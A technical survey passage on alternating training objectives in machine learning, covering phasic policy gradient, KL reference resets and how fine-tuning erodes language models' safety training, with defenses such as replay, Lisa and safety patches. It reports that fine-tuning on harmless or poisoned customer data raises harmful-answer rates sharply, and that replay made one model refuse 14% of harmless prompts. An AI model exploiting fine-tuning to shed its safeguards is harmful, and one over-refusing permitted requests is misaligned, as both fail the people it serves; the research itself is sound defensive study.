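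Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG) uses two networks and two phases. The policy phase consists of 32 rounds. In each round the agent plays, PPO updates the policy network, and the value network learns to predict the rewards. The auxiliary phase then makes six passes over the data from all 32 rounds, training the policy network on

L_joint = ½E[(V(s) − V_target(s))²] + β_clone × E[KL(π_old(·|s), π(·|s))]

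The first term trains an extra output of the policy network to predict value in each situation s. The agent never uses these predictions to act, but learning them improves the features that the policy shares. The second term penalizes any change in the agent's action probabilities from those of π_old, the policy just before the auxiliary phase. Its coefficient, β_clone, is 1 by default. This penalty preserves the agent's behavior while letting the network's weights change, whereas the proximal term that some developers use in safety fine-tuning restricts the weights themselves.

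With PPG's default settings, a policy phase has 256 gradient steps and an auxiliary phase has 3,072. In the one-weight problem, with equal curvatures and a small learning rate, this twelve-to-one ratio would leave the weight close to the auxiliary optimum. PPG's KL term prevents this by penalizing changes to the policy's current behavior during the auxiliary phase.

Cobbe and colleagues varied the length of the policy phase from 2 rounds to 32 and found that performance dropped when auxiliary phases were too frequent. Every setting made six auxiliary passes over all the data, so only the division of that training into phases changed. They suspect that each auxiliary phase disturbs the policy a little, so more phases do more damage. This would fit the stability gap, because the KL term, like a proximal term, can't oppose the first step of a phase. But a shorter policy phase also gives each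 auxiliary phase less varied data, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

PPG learned faster than PPO in nearly all of the 16 games in Procgen, a benchmark in which a program generates new levels for each game. *DNA* (Aitchison and Sweetser, 2022) uses the scores published by PPG's developers to give PPG an average normalized score of 0.75, compared with 0.58 for PPO. Cobbe and colleagues also tried a single network in which the value loss could change the shared layers only during auxiliary phases. It did almost as well as the two-network version, so having two networks isn't the main source of the gain.

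Aitchison and Sweetser criticize PPG's auxiliary phase for training on outdated targets. The policy changes over 32 rounds, so some value targets describe how well an earlier policy would have done. Their own method, DNA, keeps the separate phases but runs all of them after every round, using only the latest data. Its auxiliary phase trains the policy network to copy the value network's current predictions, again with a KL term to preserve behavior. On five Atari games, DNA beat both PPO and PPG by a wide margin, and changing PPG's settings to resemble DNA's made little difference.

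Frequent auxiliary phases therefore aren't harmful in themselves. But removing DNA's auxiliary phase lowered its Atari score by only 10%, while using the same batch size for every phase lowered it by 22%. Aitchison and Sweetser found that the policy gradient was about 12.6 times as noisy as the value gradient, so the policy needed larger batches. Much of the benefit of separate phases may come from choosing different settings for each objective. On Procgen, DNA scored 0.65 with a single run per game, behind PPG's 0.75. Aitchison and Sweetser had expected this, because agents on Procgen benefit from a large store of varied past experience.

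Moon, Lee and Song (2022), in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a different problem with PPG, which is that its value network tends to memorize recent situations when the agent trains on many levels. Their method returns to one network shared by the policy and the value function. A penalty limits changes to the value predictions while the policy trains, and a KL term limits changes to the policy while the value function trains on the larger store of data. On unseen Procgen levels, PPG scored 160 and this method scored 184.5, with PPO's score set to 100.

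### Resetting the reference model

Reinforcement learning for language models often includes a KL penalty that keeps the model close to a reference, usually a frozen copy of the model from the start of training:

objective = reward − β × KL(model, reference)

As the model learns, it moves away from the reference and the penalty grows, which can eventually stop further progress. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) addressed this by periodically replacing the reference with a recent copy of the model and resetting the optimizer's state. Their recipe, ProRL, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way on math, coding, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, with the penalty's weight β set to 0.0001.

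They reset when test scores fell or stopped improving, or when the KL term suddenly jumped, rather than on a fixed schedule. Training took eight consecutive runs. Towards the end of the first, scores became unstable, and continuing it without a reset led to a sharp drop in coding performance. After a reset, the second run continued with the same settings and its scores kept improving. This is the clearest evidence that resets help, although the effect of the new reference can't be separated from that of the cleared optimizer. Several later runs also changed the data, the reward, the number of sampled answers or the maximum answer length, so the final model's gains are weak evidence about resets.

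Resets also change what the penalty protects. If r is the reward for an answer, the best model under a KL penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

(reference's probability) × exp(r/β)

If training reaches this optimum and the result becomes the new reference, the next round multiplies by exp(r/β) again. After n rounds the factor is exp(nr/β), the same as in one round with a penalty of β/n. The penalty still limits how far the model moves in each round, but after enough resets, the original model's preferences among the answers it could give hardly matter.

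*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resetting the reference with keeping it fixed and lowering the penalty's weight to β/n in round n. The two methods have the same theoretical optimum, but resets worked better in practice. The falling weight still beat a constant one. The paper's explanation is that a recent reference keeps the model near answers that the reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences, scores accurately. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also refreshes the reference at regular intervals while training a model to reason more briefly, so that the model doesn't suddenly learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason.

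ProRL's successor, ProRL v2, uses resets and, according to *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), also switches a penalty on long answers on and off on a schedule. In *JustRL*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) tested whether such measures are necessary by training the same starting model for 4,380 steps with fixed settings and no KL penalty or resets. Their model averaged 54.87% on nine math benchmarks, compared with 53.08% for ProRL v2, and used about half as much compute. However, it trained only on math, while ProRL v2 also had to learn code, science, puzzles and instruction following. The comparison therefore shows that a model can do well in math without resets, but not whether resets help when it learns several subjects at once.

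## Safety tuning and capability tuning, one after the other

Many language models switch objectives only once. A developer trains the model to be safe, someone else fine-tunes it for a task, and nobody returns to the safety data. A single switch can't produce a limit cycle, but it can cause forgetting, and how much the model forgets may depend on which objective came first.

### Both orders compared

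In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on pairs of tasks in both orders. They used the version without chat training because refusals would have made answers harder to score. The capability tasks were grade-school science questions (ARC), five-choice common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA), and yes-or-no common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA 2.0).

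The safety tasks were more varied. In ToxiGenQA, the model labels statements about 13 demographic groups as toxic or not. In BBQ, it answers three-choice questions that invite stereotypes, and for half of the training questions the right answer is that nobody can tell. In SaFeRDialogues, it replies to someone who has objected to an unsafe remark, and a classifier judges the reply. Each phase lasted 100 steps, and the results are averages over three runs.

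| Safety task | Capability task | Safety points lost, safety first | Capability points lost, capability first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGenQA | ARC | 6.9 | 0.1 |
| ToxiGenQA | CommonsenseQA | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| ToxiGenQA | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | 38.1 | 9.3 |
| BBQ | ARC | 43.5 | 1.0 |
| BBQ | CommonsenseQA | 46.9 | 16.9 |
| BBQ | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | 13.5 | 7.4 |
| SaFeRDialogues | ARC | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| SaFeRDialogues | CommonsenseQA | 0.8 | 0.0 |
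| SaFeRDialogues | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | 4.4 | −1.0 |

In all nine pairs, the model lost more accuracy on the first task when that task was the safety one. The average loss was 18 points for safety and 4 for capability, but the losses varied widely. Accuracy on BBQ fell from 98% to 55% after training on ARC, while accuracy on ARC fell by one point after training on BBQ. SaFeRDialogues never lost more than 4.4 points, and CommonsenseQA lost 17 after training on BBQ, more than the safety task lost in six of the nine pairs.

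Points of accuracy also exaggerate the contrast for CommonsenseQA 2.0, because the model started at only 61% and guessing gives about 50%, so it had about 11 points to lose. After training on ToxiGenQA, it had lost 84% of its lead over guessing. In the opposite order, it lost 92% of its lead on ToxiGenQA, which is not very different. For BBQ and CommonsenseQA 2.0 the result reverses, with the model losing 21% of its lead on BBQ and 67% on CommonsenseQA 2.0.

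The largest losses on BBQ may come from training on ARC and CommonsenseQA, which always have a correct answer among the lettered choices. This may teach the model to stop choosing "can't answer". If it then got all the ambiguous questions wrong and the others right, it would score about 50%, close to the 55% and 51% that Ung and colleagues measured. They also found that the model generally did much worse on the ambiguous questions.

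The losses were uneven within tasks too. After each of the three capability tasks, the model's accuracy on ToxiGenQA fell most for statements about Muslims, up to 10 points more than the average drop.

Later training can also easily undo a model's refusals of harmful requests, which none of these tasks test. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 refusals, after which it gave no harmful answers on their test. Fine-tuning it on 100 harmless examples then raised the rate of harmful answers to 60%. When they trained the model to answer science questions instead, the same fine-tuning lowered its accuracy from 91% to 77%.

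### Sharp minima and large updates

Ung and colleagues explain the asymmetry by the curvature of the first task's loss. If the first phase ends at a minimum, the gradient there is zero, and a Taylor expansion leaves

forgetting ≈ ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ ½ρ‖Δ‖²

where Δ is the change in the weights during the second phase, H is the Hessian of the first loss, and ρ is the curvature in its steepest direction. In the one-weight problem, moving the weight 0.1 away from A's optimum raises A's loss by 0.005 if the curvature is 1, and by 0.05 if it is 10.

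Estimates of ρ for each task showed much sharper minima for BBQ and ToxiGenQA than for the capability tasks. SaFeRDialogues, which the model hardly forgot, had a flatter minimum. Curvature accounted for 85% of the variation in average forgetting, but this figure comes from a line fitted to only six tasks. Curvature in the steepest direction also gives only an upper bound on forgetting, because training on the second task may not move the weights in that direction.

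The formula implies that larger updates in the second phase cause more forgetting, and a higher learning rate in that phase did increase forgetting of all three safety tasks. The first phase's learning rate had no consistent effect. Raising it reduced later forgetting of BBQ and SaFeRDialogues but increased forgetting of ToxiGenQA, perhaps because the model had not finished learning ToxiGenQA at the lowest rate.

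Guo and colleagues' measurements complicate this account, because the sharpness in their model appeared after the switch to harmless fine-tuning. They measured curvature with the Fisher matrix, which describes how strongly a model's output probabilities respond to changes in its weights. In most layers, safety training made the curvature for refusals about a hundred times smaller than in the starting model. Harmless fine-tuning then raised it by a factor of 11 in part of the last layer, compared with a factor of 1.2 for science questions.

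It could be a symptom of lost refusals as well as a cause. Guo and colleagues estimated the matrix from gradients of the loss on refusals. These gradients are small when the model refuses confidently and grow as it stops refusing.

Conflict between the gradients of the two objectives seems to explain only part of the damage. Guo and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the 100 harmless examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful data. A model with lighter safety training then gave harmful answers 54% of the time, compared with 83% after fine-tuning on randomly chosen examples. A second way of choosing the examples helped less, and in one case did worse than random choice.

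### Better optimizer settings

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that much of the safety loss comes from poor optimizer settings. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless instructions and initially got unsafe answers to 16% of harmful prompts. By lowering the learning rate, enlarging the batches and training for longer to compensate, they reduced this to about 5%, with similar quality on ordinary instructions. They got it down to about 3% by using a running average of the weights:

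average ← m × average + (1 − m) × current weights

Here m is a number below 1. The average starts at the original model and follows the current weights with a delay, so it drifts less than they do.

The choice of data mattered at least as much. Fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset led to 18% unsafe answers, while fine-tuning on a similarly large sample from the ORCA dataset led to 0.2%. Kim and colleagues counted these answers by looking for refusal phrases, which is a crude test.

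Kim and colleagues' results fit the curvature formula, since gentler training should make Δ smaller. They did not train in the opposite order, so their experiments can't show whether good settings remove the asymmetry.

Guo and colleagues used a learning rate that Kim and colleagues consider high. In the Llama model trained on 10,000 refusals, fine-tuning also cut the score on a general knowledge test from 63% to 47%, which suggests it damaged much more than safety. With LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, harmful answers reached only 11% and the knowledge score did not fall. But in Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary fine-tuning raised harmful answers from 0% to 68% while lowering the knowledge score by only five points, so harsh training settings probably don't fully explain the loss of safety.

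### How the loss grows with time

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, calculated how fast safety declines when the new task's first updates don't affect it. They use the same quadratic formula, with the Fisher matrix in place of H. Two weights are enough to follow the argument:

safety loss = (λ/2)x²

task loss = Gy + hxy

Training on the task starts at x = y = 0, where its gradient points only along y, so the first step leaves the safety loss unchanged. But the gradient along x is hy, which stops being zero once y moves. After a short training time t (the learning rate times the number of steps),

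y ≈ −Gt

x ≈ hGt²/2

safety loss ≈ λh²G²t⁴/8

The safety loss grows like t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies it by 16. If the task's gradient had pointed partly along x from the start, the loss would have grown like t², and doubling the time would have multiplied it by only four. Because t⁴ growth starts more slowly and then accelerates, it could look like a sudden failure, and a developer who checked only the first update would miss it.

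The theorem gives a lower bound of this form for early training with infinitely small steps. It assumes that the model starts exactly at the optimum for safety, that safety depends on a few steep directions, and that the task's gradient is initially almost perpendicular to them. It also assumes that the task's curvature bends the path towards those directions (in the example, that h isn't zero). Springer and colleagues call the decline inevitable under these conditions, but the last condition nearly assumes the result.

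Their experiments test parts of the theory, but not whether the loss grows like t⁴. In two small language models, safety did depend mostly on a few directions. With full fine-tuning, most of the datasets that made the models more harmful also moved the weights further along those directions, but with LoRA the relationship was unclear. They calculated this movement from the finished model, so developers can't use it as a warning before training.

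### Lost safety can return quickly

Ung and colleagues added a third phase that trained the model on the safety task again. Training for 100 steps on 5% of the original data, or roughly 110 examples for most tasks, restored nearly all the lost accuracy. Five steps with access to all the data had a similar effect. The model lost a little capability, most on CommonsenseQA 2.0 and least on ARC.

Refusals can return with even less data. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to bring the rate of harmful answers back to 0%. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, they needed 50. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* reports that, in one case, fine-tuning lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety score from 100% to 0%, and ten passes over ten refusals raised it to about 99%. A model that refused everything would also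 do well on such tests, but Guo and colleagues' models kept most of their benchmark scores. One reading score fell by 11 points.

High curvature could explain both the damage and the quick repair. When an objective has high curvature, a given drift from its optimum raises its loss more, but training on it also closes the distance faster. In the one-weight problem with a learning rate of 0.05, five steps on A leave 3% of the distance to A's optimum if A's curvature is 10, but 77% if it is 1.

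Some of the safety tuning may also survive inside the model, as in the experiments with deleted grammar rules. Guo and colleagues found that signs of a refusal still built up across the fine-tuned model's layers, but signs of compliance became stronger. Starting the answer with an apology cut harmful answers from 60% to 2%. This drop is weaker evidence of surviving safety tuning than it looks, because a model tends to continue a refusal once it has begun one.

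A developer who controls the end of training can therefore add a short final safety phase with little effort, but that phase doesn't protect the model if someone else fine-tunes it later.

### Alignment data before post-training

A developer could instead teach the behavior before post-training, hoping that later phases would be less likely to erase it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. About 1% of one model's training text consisted of synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved well in high-stakes situations. When asked to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action, this model chose the misaligned one 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without the documents. On questions for which the researchers had written no documents, the rates were 6% and 40%.

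Much of the difference remained after identical post-training. With a prompt encouraging good behavior, the rates on the first set of questions were then 9% and 34%. But the post-training included about 150,000 safety examples, so this was a milder test than a long phase of capability training alone would have been. The documents also lowered the model's average score across seven capability benchmarks by two to four points.

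The experiment gives little reason to add the documents early in base training. Adding them only in the last 1% took about a tenth as many documents as adding them throughout, and after the same post-training the two results were within two points of each other.

In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for assigning crews to trading runs. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. When the charter and profit later favored different choices, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

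Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favored profit over the charter reduced this to 13%. The ambiguous examples fit both motives, so the starting weights could determine which one the model learned, much as a linear model stops at the solution nearest to where it began. The 164 examples fit only the profit motive, so the starting weights could no longer determine the outcome. The change did not show in conversation, because both versions of the model endorsed the charter about equally often.

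The midtrained model also applied rules inconsistently when fine-tuning had not demonstrated them. It followed two such rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model trained without the charter documents. In a separate test with a smaller model, replacing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning reduced midtraining's advantage from 34 points to 8.

Results from the large AI companies are mixed too. Baines and colleagues cite work at OpenAI in which the effects of midtraining tended to disappear during reasoning training, and work at Anthropic in which some effects survived reinforcement learning.

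Midtraining may still slow forgetting. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) studied two versions of Qwen3-32B trained to be less self-interested, one of which had gone through midtraining first. They continued training both on harmless examples and measured how often each misbehaved in simulated scenarios, including some where it could kill someone. At worst, the version without midtraining lost 88% of its improvement, while the midtrained one lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single run.

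### Replaying safety data

A developer can also replay safety data during the second phase instead of repairing the model afterwards. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 safety examples and then on math or code, comparing several ways to prevent forgetting. The methods that used stored safety data had one safety example for every 20 task examples.

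| Method | Unsafe answers after math | Math score | Unsafe answers after code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% |
| Replay, matching the safe model's original outputs | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% |
| Correcting updates that would raise the safety loss | 0.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% |
| Keeping internal features similar on task data | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% |
| Penalizing changes to important weights | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% |

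Replay almost eliminated unsafe answers for about three points of math performance. The penalty on weight changes did much worse, although it follows almost directly from the curvature formula:

penalty = (λ/2) Σ F_i(w_i − w_i,safe)²

F_i estimates how much weight i matters for safety. Unlike the full formula, the penalty treats each weight separately, so it misses damage from combinations of changes. The F_i values also come from the original safe model and may become outdated as the weights change. A larger λ might have protected safety better, but the penalty had already cut the coding score from 20.7% to 8.5%.

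Replay can make a model too cautious. In runs where a tenth of the math data was harmful, replay kept unsafe answers to 2.3%, but the model refused 14% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, compared with 1.3% without replay. Using 50 safety examples instead of 250 raised unsafe answers only to 3.5%.

The timing of replay also matters when replay is used to protect capability. De la Fuente and Conmy found that training Qwen3-32B on aligned answers written by Claude lowered its score on difficult science questions. Mixing general instructions with Qwen's own answers into this training preserved most of the score and kept the aligned behavior. When they added these examples only after the alignment training, the science score recovered but the aligned behavior weakened.

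## Switching between alignment data and user data during fine-tuning

A provider that fine-tunes a model on a customer's data can alternate between phases of training on that data and phases on its own safety data. This matters most when the customer's data contains harmful examples, whether by accident or as a deliberate attack. The provider can't easily separate these examples from the rest, and the model's score on the customer's task doesn't reveal them. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, making 5% of a film-review dataset harmful raised the model's rate of harmful answers from 34.6% to 49.1%, while its accuracy on the reviews stayed at 95.3%.

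Harmful examples also make the objectives conflict because, as Alssum and colleagues point out, they contradict what the model learned in safety training.

Huang and colleagues call their schedule bi-state optimization. After the initial safety training, each cycle takes K₁ steps to reduce f, the loss on the provider's alignment data (safe answers), and then K₂ steps to reduce h, the loss on the customer's data. If K₁ is zero, this is ordinary fine-tuning.

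### Dividing the steps between safety and the task

Huang and colleagues kept the cycle at 1,000 steps and varied the split between alignment data and user data, using film reviews with 10% harmful examples. The harmful score is the percentage of answers to unseen harmful prompts that a moderation model flags. The last column shows how much of the gap between the two extremes each schedule closed.

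| Alignment steps / user steps | Harmful score | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 / 0 | 34.0 | 100% |
| 900 / 100 | 37.3 | 81% |
| 700 / 300 | 42.2 | 53% |
| 500 / 500 | 46.0 | 32% |
| 300 / 700 | 46.4 | 30% |
| 100 / 900 | 48.4 | 18% |
| 0 / 1000 | 51.6 | 0% |

According to the paper, cutting the alignment steps can raise the harmful score by up to 17.6 points. That figure is the difference between the first and last rows, and neither schedule alternates, because the first never trains on the customer's data and the last never returns to the safety data. Among the schedules that do alternate, the scores span 11.1 points, and going from equal phases to 100/900 raises the score by only 2.4. Some of these differences may be noise, since the paper also reports a score of 49.0 for the 100/900 schedule in another experiment.

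Even equal phases prevented only about a third of the damage. The 900/100 schedule did much better, but this may be partly because the model trained less on the harmful examples. In a run of fixed length, that schedule takes only a ninth as many steps on the customer's data as the 100/900 schedule. Huang and colleagues don't report task accuracy for this comparison, so we can't tell whether the safer schedule made the model worse at the customer's task.

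### Excess drift

To find out why short alignment phases work badly, Huang and colleagues tracked the model during training. With these short phases, the loss on the alignment data kept rising. They also measured the size of the joint objective's gradient, ‖∇f(w) + ∇h(w)‖, which should approach zero if training is settling at a joint optimum. It came close to zero only with the 900/100 split, which also had the least drift between switches. They suggest that excess drift could be the cause, because a phase that moves the weights too far leaves them suited to only one of the losses.

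This evidence is correlational, because changing the split changes both the drift and how much training each dataset gets. An unequal split can also fail the gradient test with hardly any drift, because short phases move the model toward the minimum of K₁f + K₂h, where the gradient of the unweighted sum f + h need not be zero. Unequal weighting can't be the whole explanation, though, because 900/100 is just as unequal as 100/900 and came close to passing.

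### A proximal term in each phase

Their remedy, Lisa (short for "lazy safety alignment"), adds a proximal term to both phases:

alignment phase: minimize f(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − w_t‖²

user phase: minimize h(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − w̃_{t+1}‖²

Here w_t denotes the weights at the end of the last user phase, and w̃_{t+1} denotes the weights at the end of the next alignment phase. Each phase therefore pulls the model back towards where the phase began, and ρ sets how strongly.

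The penalty limits how far a phase can go, however many steps it has. If the alignment phase runs until it reaches its minimum, the gradient of the whole expression is zero there:

∇f(w̃_{t+1}) + ρ(w̃_{t+1} − w_t) = 0

The distance moved is therefore ‖∇f(w̃_{t+1})‖/ρ. In the one-weight problem with both curvatures equal to 1, a completed phase leaves a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the distance to the current optimum. Putting this into the swing formula gives

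swing = 2/(1 + 2ρ)

With ρ = 2, the weight moves only between 0.2 and −0.2, however long the phases are.

If both phases run to completion, the compromise between the two objectives also no longer depends on how the steps are split. With unequal curvatures a and b, the switch points approach (a − b)/(a + b) as ρ grows, whatever K₁ and K₂ are. That point minimizes the unweighted sum of the objectives. A provider could then run fewer alignment steps than user steps without giving safety less weight, as long as the shorter phase is still long enough to finish.

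A stronger penalty also slows progress. With equal curvatures, a fraction (ρ/(1 + ρ))² of the distance to the limit cycle remains after each cycle, which is 44% for ρ = 2 and 98% for ρ = 100. The film-review runs lasted about 20,000 steps, or 20 cycles. With ρ = 100, 67% of the original distance would remain at that point. A strong penalty can therefore make a model look safe simply by keeping it near its starting point.

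### What the convergence theorem requires

Huang and colleagues prove a form of convergence for Lisa if ρ is larger than L, the smoothness constant of the two losses, which limits how quickly each gradient can change as the weights move. When ρ exceeds L, the penalty outweighs any downward curvature in the loss, so each phase has a single minimum even if the original loss has several. The proof also assumes that training reaches this minimum exactly in every phase, that some subsequence of the weights converges, and that the losses have a fairly common regularity property, which determines the speed of convergence.

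The conclusion is that

∇f(w̃*) + ∇h(w*) = 0

where w̃* and w* are the limits of the weights after alignment phases and after user phases. The paper describes this as a stationary point of the joint objective, but the two gradients may come from different points. In the one-weight example with ρ = 2, the gradient of f at 0.2 is −0.8 and the gradient of h at −0.2 is 0.8. They cancel, as the theorem promises, while the weight goes on moving 0.4 in every phase. The theorem therefore allows a limit cycle. The distance between its two ends is ‖∇f(w̃*)‖/ρ, which is zero only if w̃* is already a stationary point of f.

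The experiments also differ from the theorem's setting. They set ρ = 1 without estimating L, and used a default of 100 alignment steps, which may be too few to complete a phase.

### What the proximal term achieved

The following scores are averages over five versions of the film-review data, in which 0% to 30% of the examples were harmful. Alternation used the 100/900 split.

| Method | Harmful score | Task accuracy |
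|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 48.3 | 95.3% |
| Mixing in alignment data | 43.3 | 95.3% |
| Alternating, no proximal term | 46.1 | 95.2% |
| Alternating with proximal term (Lisa) | 39.6 | 94.8% |
| Proximal term, no alignment data | 32.5 | 87.0% |

On average, Lisa's harmful score is 6.54 points lower than plain alternation's, and its accuracy is 0.43 points lower. The paper incorrectly describes these average differences as "up to" figures. The largest single reduction in harmful score was 9.4 points, when 5% of the data was harmful. Lisa had no advantage on clean data, because ordinary fine-tuning had hardly damaged safety there.

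Varying ρ is a better test of the drift explanation than varying the split, because it keeps the amount of training on each dataset the same. As ρ rose from 0 to 10, the harmful score fell from 49.0 to 36.3 and accuracy fell from 95.4% to 94.5%. Limiting movement therefore seems to protect safety, but the table's last row shows that it does so even without alternation. The harm may come from the model's total distance from the original safe weights, not specifically from drift between switches.

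The alignment phases mainly recovered accuracy. On grade-school math, adding them raised accuracy from 4.2% to 14.3%, while the harmful score stayed at about 34 or 35. Without alignment phases, the penalty keeps pulling the model towards the original. In Lisa, each switch saves a new reference point, so the model can move further from the original over many cycles. A test that moved the reference point without alignment data would show how much the safe answers contributed.

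Lisa lowered the harmful score on every model and task in the paper, but its effect on accuracy varied.

| Model and task | Harmful score, plain alternation | Harmful score, Lisa | Accuracy, plain alternation | Accuracy, Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B, math | 48.0 | 35.0 | 7.4% | 2.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, math | 48.0 | 36.8 | 23.0% | 17.9% |
| Mistral-7B, math | 43.4 | 36.7 | 23.4% | 28.0% |
| Mistral-7B, film reviews | 45.9 | 39.8 | 95.5% | 96.0% |
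| Mistral-7B, news topics | 47.8 | 40.5 | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| Mistral-7B, general instructions | 37.4 | 33.1 | 41.8% | 41.4% |

For general instructions, accuracy means how often a judge preferred the model's answer to an older model's. Accuracy fell much more on math than the 0.43 points it fell on film reviews. OPT-2.7B lost two thirds of its accuracy. Devoting more steps to the customer's data lowered Lisa's math accuracy, from 18.7% with 900 steps on alignment data and 100 on the customer's data to 14.3% with 100 and 900.

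Lisa took 125 seconds per 1,000 steps, compared with 119 for plain alternation and 116 for ordinary fine-tuning. The provider must repeat the alignment phases for every customer, so the extra computation grows with the number of fine-tuning requests. Huang and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning and left open whether Lisa would work with safety training based on reinforcement learning.

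### Later comparisons with mixing

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, mixing was safer than plain alternation on film reviews and news topics, but slightly less safe on math. Lisa was safer than both on average. Three later studies also compared Lisa with mixing. *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used news topics. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (Ham, Choi and colleagues, 2025) and *Jailbreak to Protect* (Ham, Jang and colleagues, 2026), both led by Seokil Ham, used grade-school math. The table averages their results over datasets with different shares of harmful examples, up to 20% for news and 50% for math.

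| Study | Harmful score, ordinary | Harmful score, mixing | Harmful score, Lisa | Accuracy, mixing | Accuracy, Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 21.5 | 16.2 | 14.5 | 83.9% | 79.9% |
| Ham and colleagues, 2025 | 36.8 | 23.0 | 20.4 | 41.9% | 37.8% |
| Ham and colleagues, 2026 | 67.0 | 36.1 | 39.6 | 68.7% | 68.5% |

In two of the studies, Lisa was slightly safer than mixing but about four points less accurate. In the third, it was slightly less safe and equally accurate. These results give little reason to prefer separate phases to mixing. Lisa also has a proximal term, which mixing lacks, so a fairer test of timing would use the same term in both.

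The 2026 study by Ham and colleagues suggests that the share of harmful data affects how well mixing and Lisa work. On clean data, mixing had a harmful score of 7.9 and Lisa 14.7. With 10% harmful examples, the scores were 19.6 and 29.9. From 30% upwards, the difference between them was smaller than the variation between runs, and neither method worked well. When all the examples were harmful, both scored about 74. At 10% harmful data, Lisa was safer than mixing on Gemma and Qwen models, but not on Llama. Lisa took 11.4 minutes of computing time, compared with 4.2 for mixing.

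Lisa depends heavily on a safe starting point. When Yang and colleagues applied it to a base model without prior safety training, the average harmful score was 26.3, worse than ordinary fine-tuning of the safe model. This would be expected of a penalty that keeps weights near their starting values. Even when Lisa started from the safe model, its harmful score rose from 5.6 with 500 customer examples to 24.8 with 2,500, twice the score of ordinary fine-tuning with 2,500 examples.

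Mixing avoided this problem in the 2025 study by Ham and colleagues, who trained a base model on 1,000 safety examples and 1,000 customer examples together. With 10% harmful data, the model had a harmful score of 2.0 and a math accuracy of 47.9%, compared with 5.3 and 38.9% for Lisa. Mixing worked even though the safety and task gradients pointed in opposing directions in 37% of their measurements.

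Mixing in a small share of safety data may be enough to prevent most misbehavior outside the fine-tuning topic. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) trained a model on bad legal advice, which also made it misbehave on general questions 25% of the time. Interleaving 1% safe data halved this rate, and 5% reduced it to 0.8%. Raising the share to 50% helped little more. However, the safe data hardly changed the model's behavior on legal questions. Each figure comes from a single run.

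### Other defenses

Removing harmful examples before training can matter more than the schedule. When Ham and colleagues filtered the math data in their 2025 study, ordinary fine-tuning, mixing and Lisa all had average harmful scores below 2, though Lisa's accuracy was five points lower than mixing's. The researchers had trained the filter on examples from the same collection as the harmful data, which probably made those examples easier to detect. Filtering failed on general instructions, where ordinary fine-tuning still scored 46.5, compared with 8.6 for Lisa and 4.9 for mixing.

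*Antibody* (2026) compares Lisa with defenses that prepare the model before the customer's data arrives. On math, Lisa cut the average harmful score from 16.5 to 4.4, but its accuracy of 9.4% was the lowest of the five methods. *Antibody*'s own method had a harmful score of 1.1 and an accuracy of 15.1%. It first trains the model so that harmful examples produce small gradients, then gives less weight to customer examples that the model is more likely to refuse than to answer. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) says Lisa maintains accuracy even when alignment takes a tenth of the steps, which is true for film reviews but often not for math.

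The method in *Jailbreak to Protect* needs no safety data during the customer's training. The provider attaches a small set of extra weights that makes the model temporarily unsafe. Because the model is already unsafe, harmful examples have little effect on the weights being trained, which mostly learn the task. Afterwards, the provider removes the unsafe weights and adds another set trained to restore refusals. The harmful score stayed between 8 and 9 at every share of harmful data, including 100%, and math accuracy was higher than with Lisa or mixing. Preparing the two sets took 30 minutes, but the provider can reuse them for every customer.

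A provider can also alternate before any customer fine-tunes the model. *TRACE* (2026) repeatedly simulates a customer's fine-tuning on a mixture of harmful and ordinary data, then trains a safety patch to repair the result. The main weights stay frozen while the patch trains on refusals and ordinary tasks, so the two phases don't overwrite each other's weights, unlike in Lisa. The patch also learns to work on models at different stages of damage.

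## Switching between demonstrations and preferences

Both of Lisa's phases train the model on example answers, so a switch changes only the data. If a developer alternates between SFT and DPO, the loss changes too. Most developers run one long phase of each. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) still trains this way. It always starts with SFT because SFT teaches the model an answer format that DPO and reinforcement learning then rely on. Fernando and colleagues argue instead for switching between SFT and DPO throughout training.

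### The two losses

Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. The SFT loss is

f_SFT = −average of ln π(y|x)
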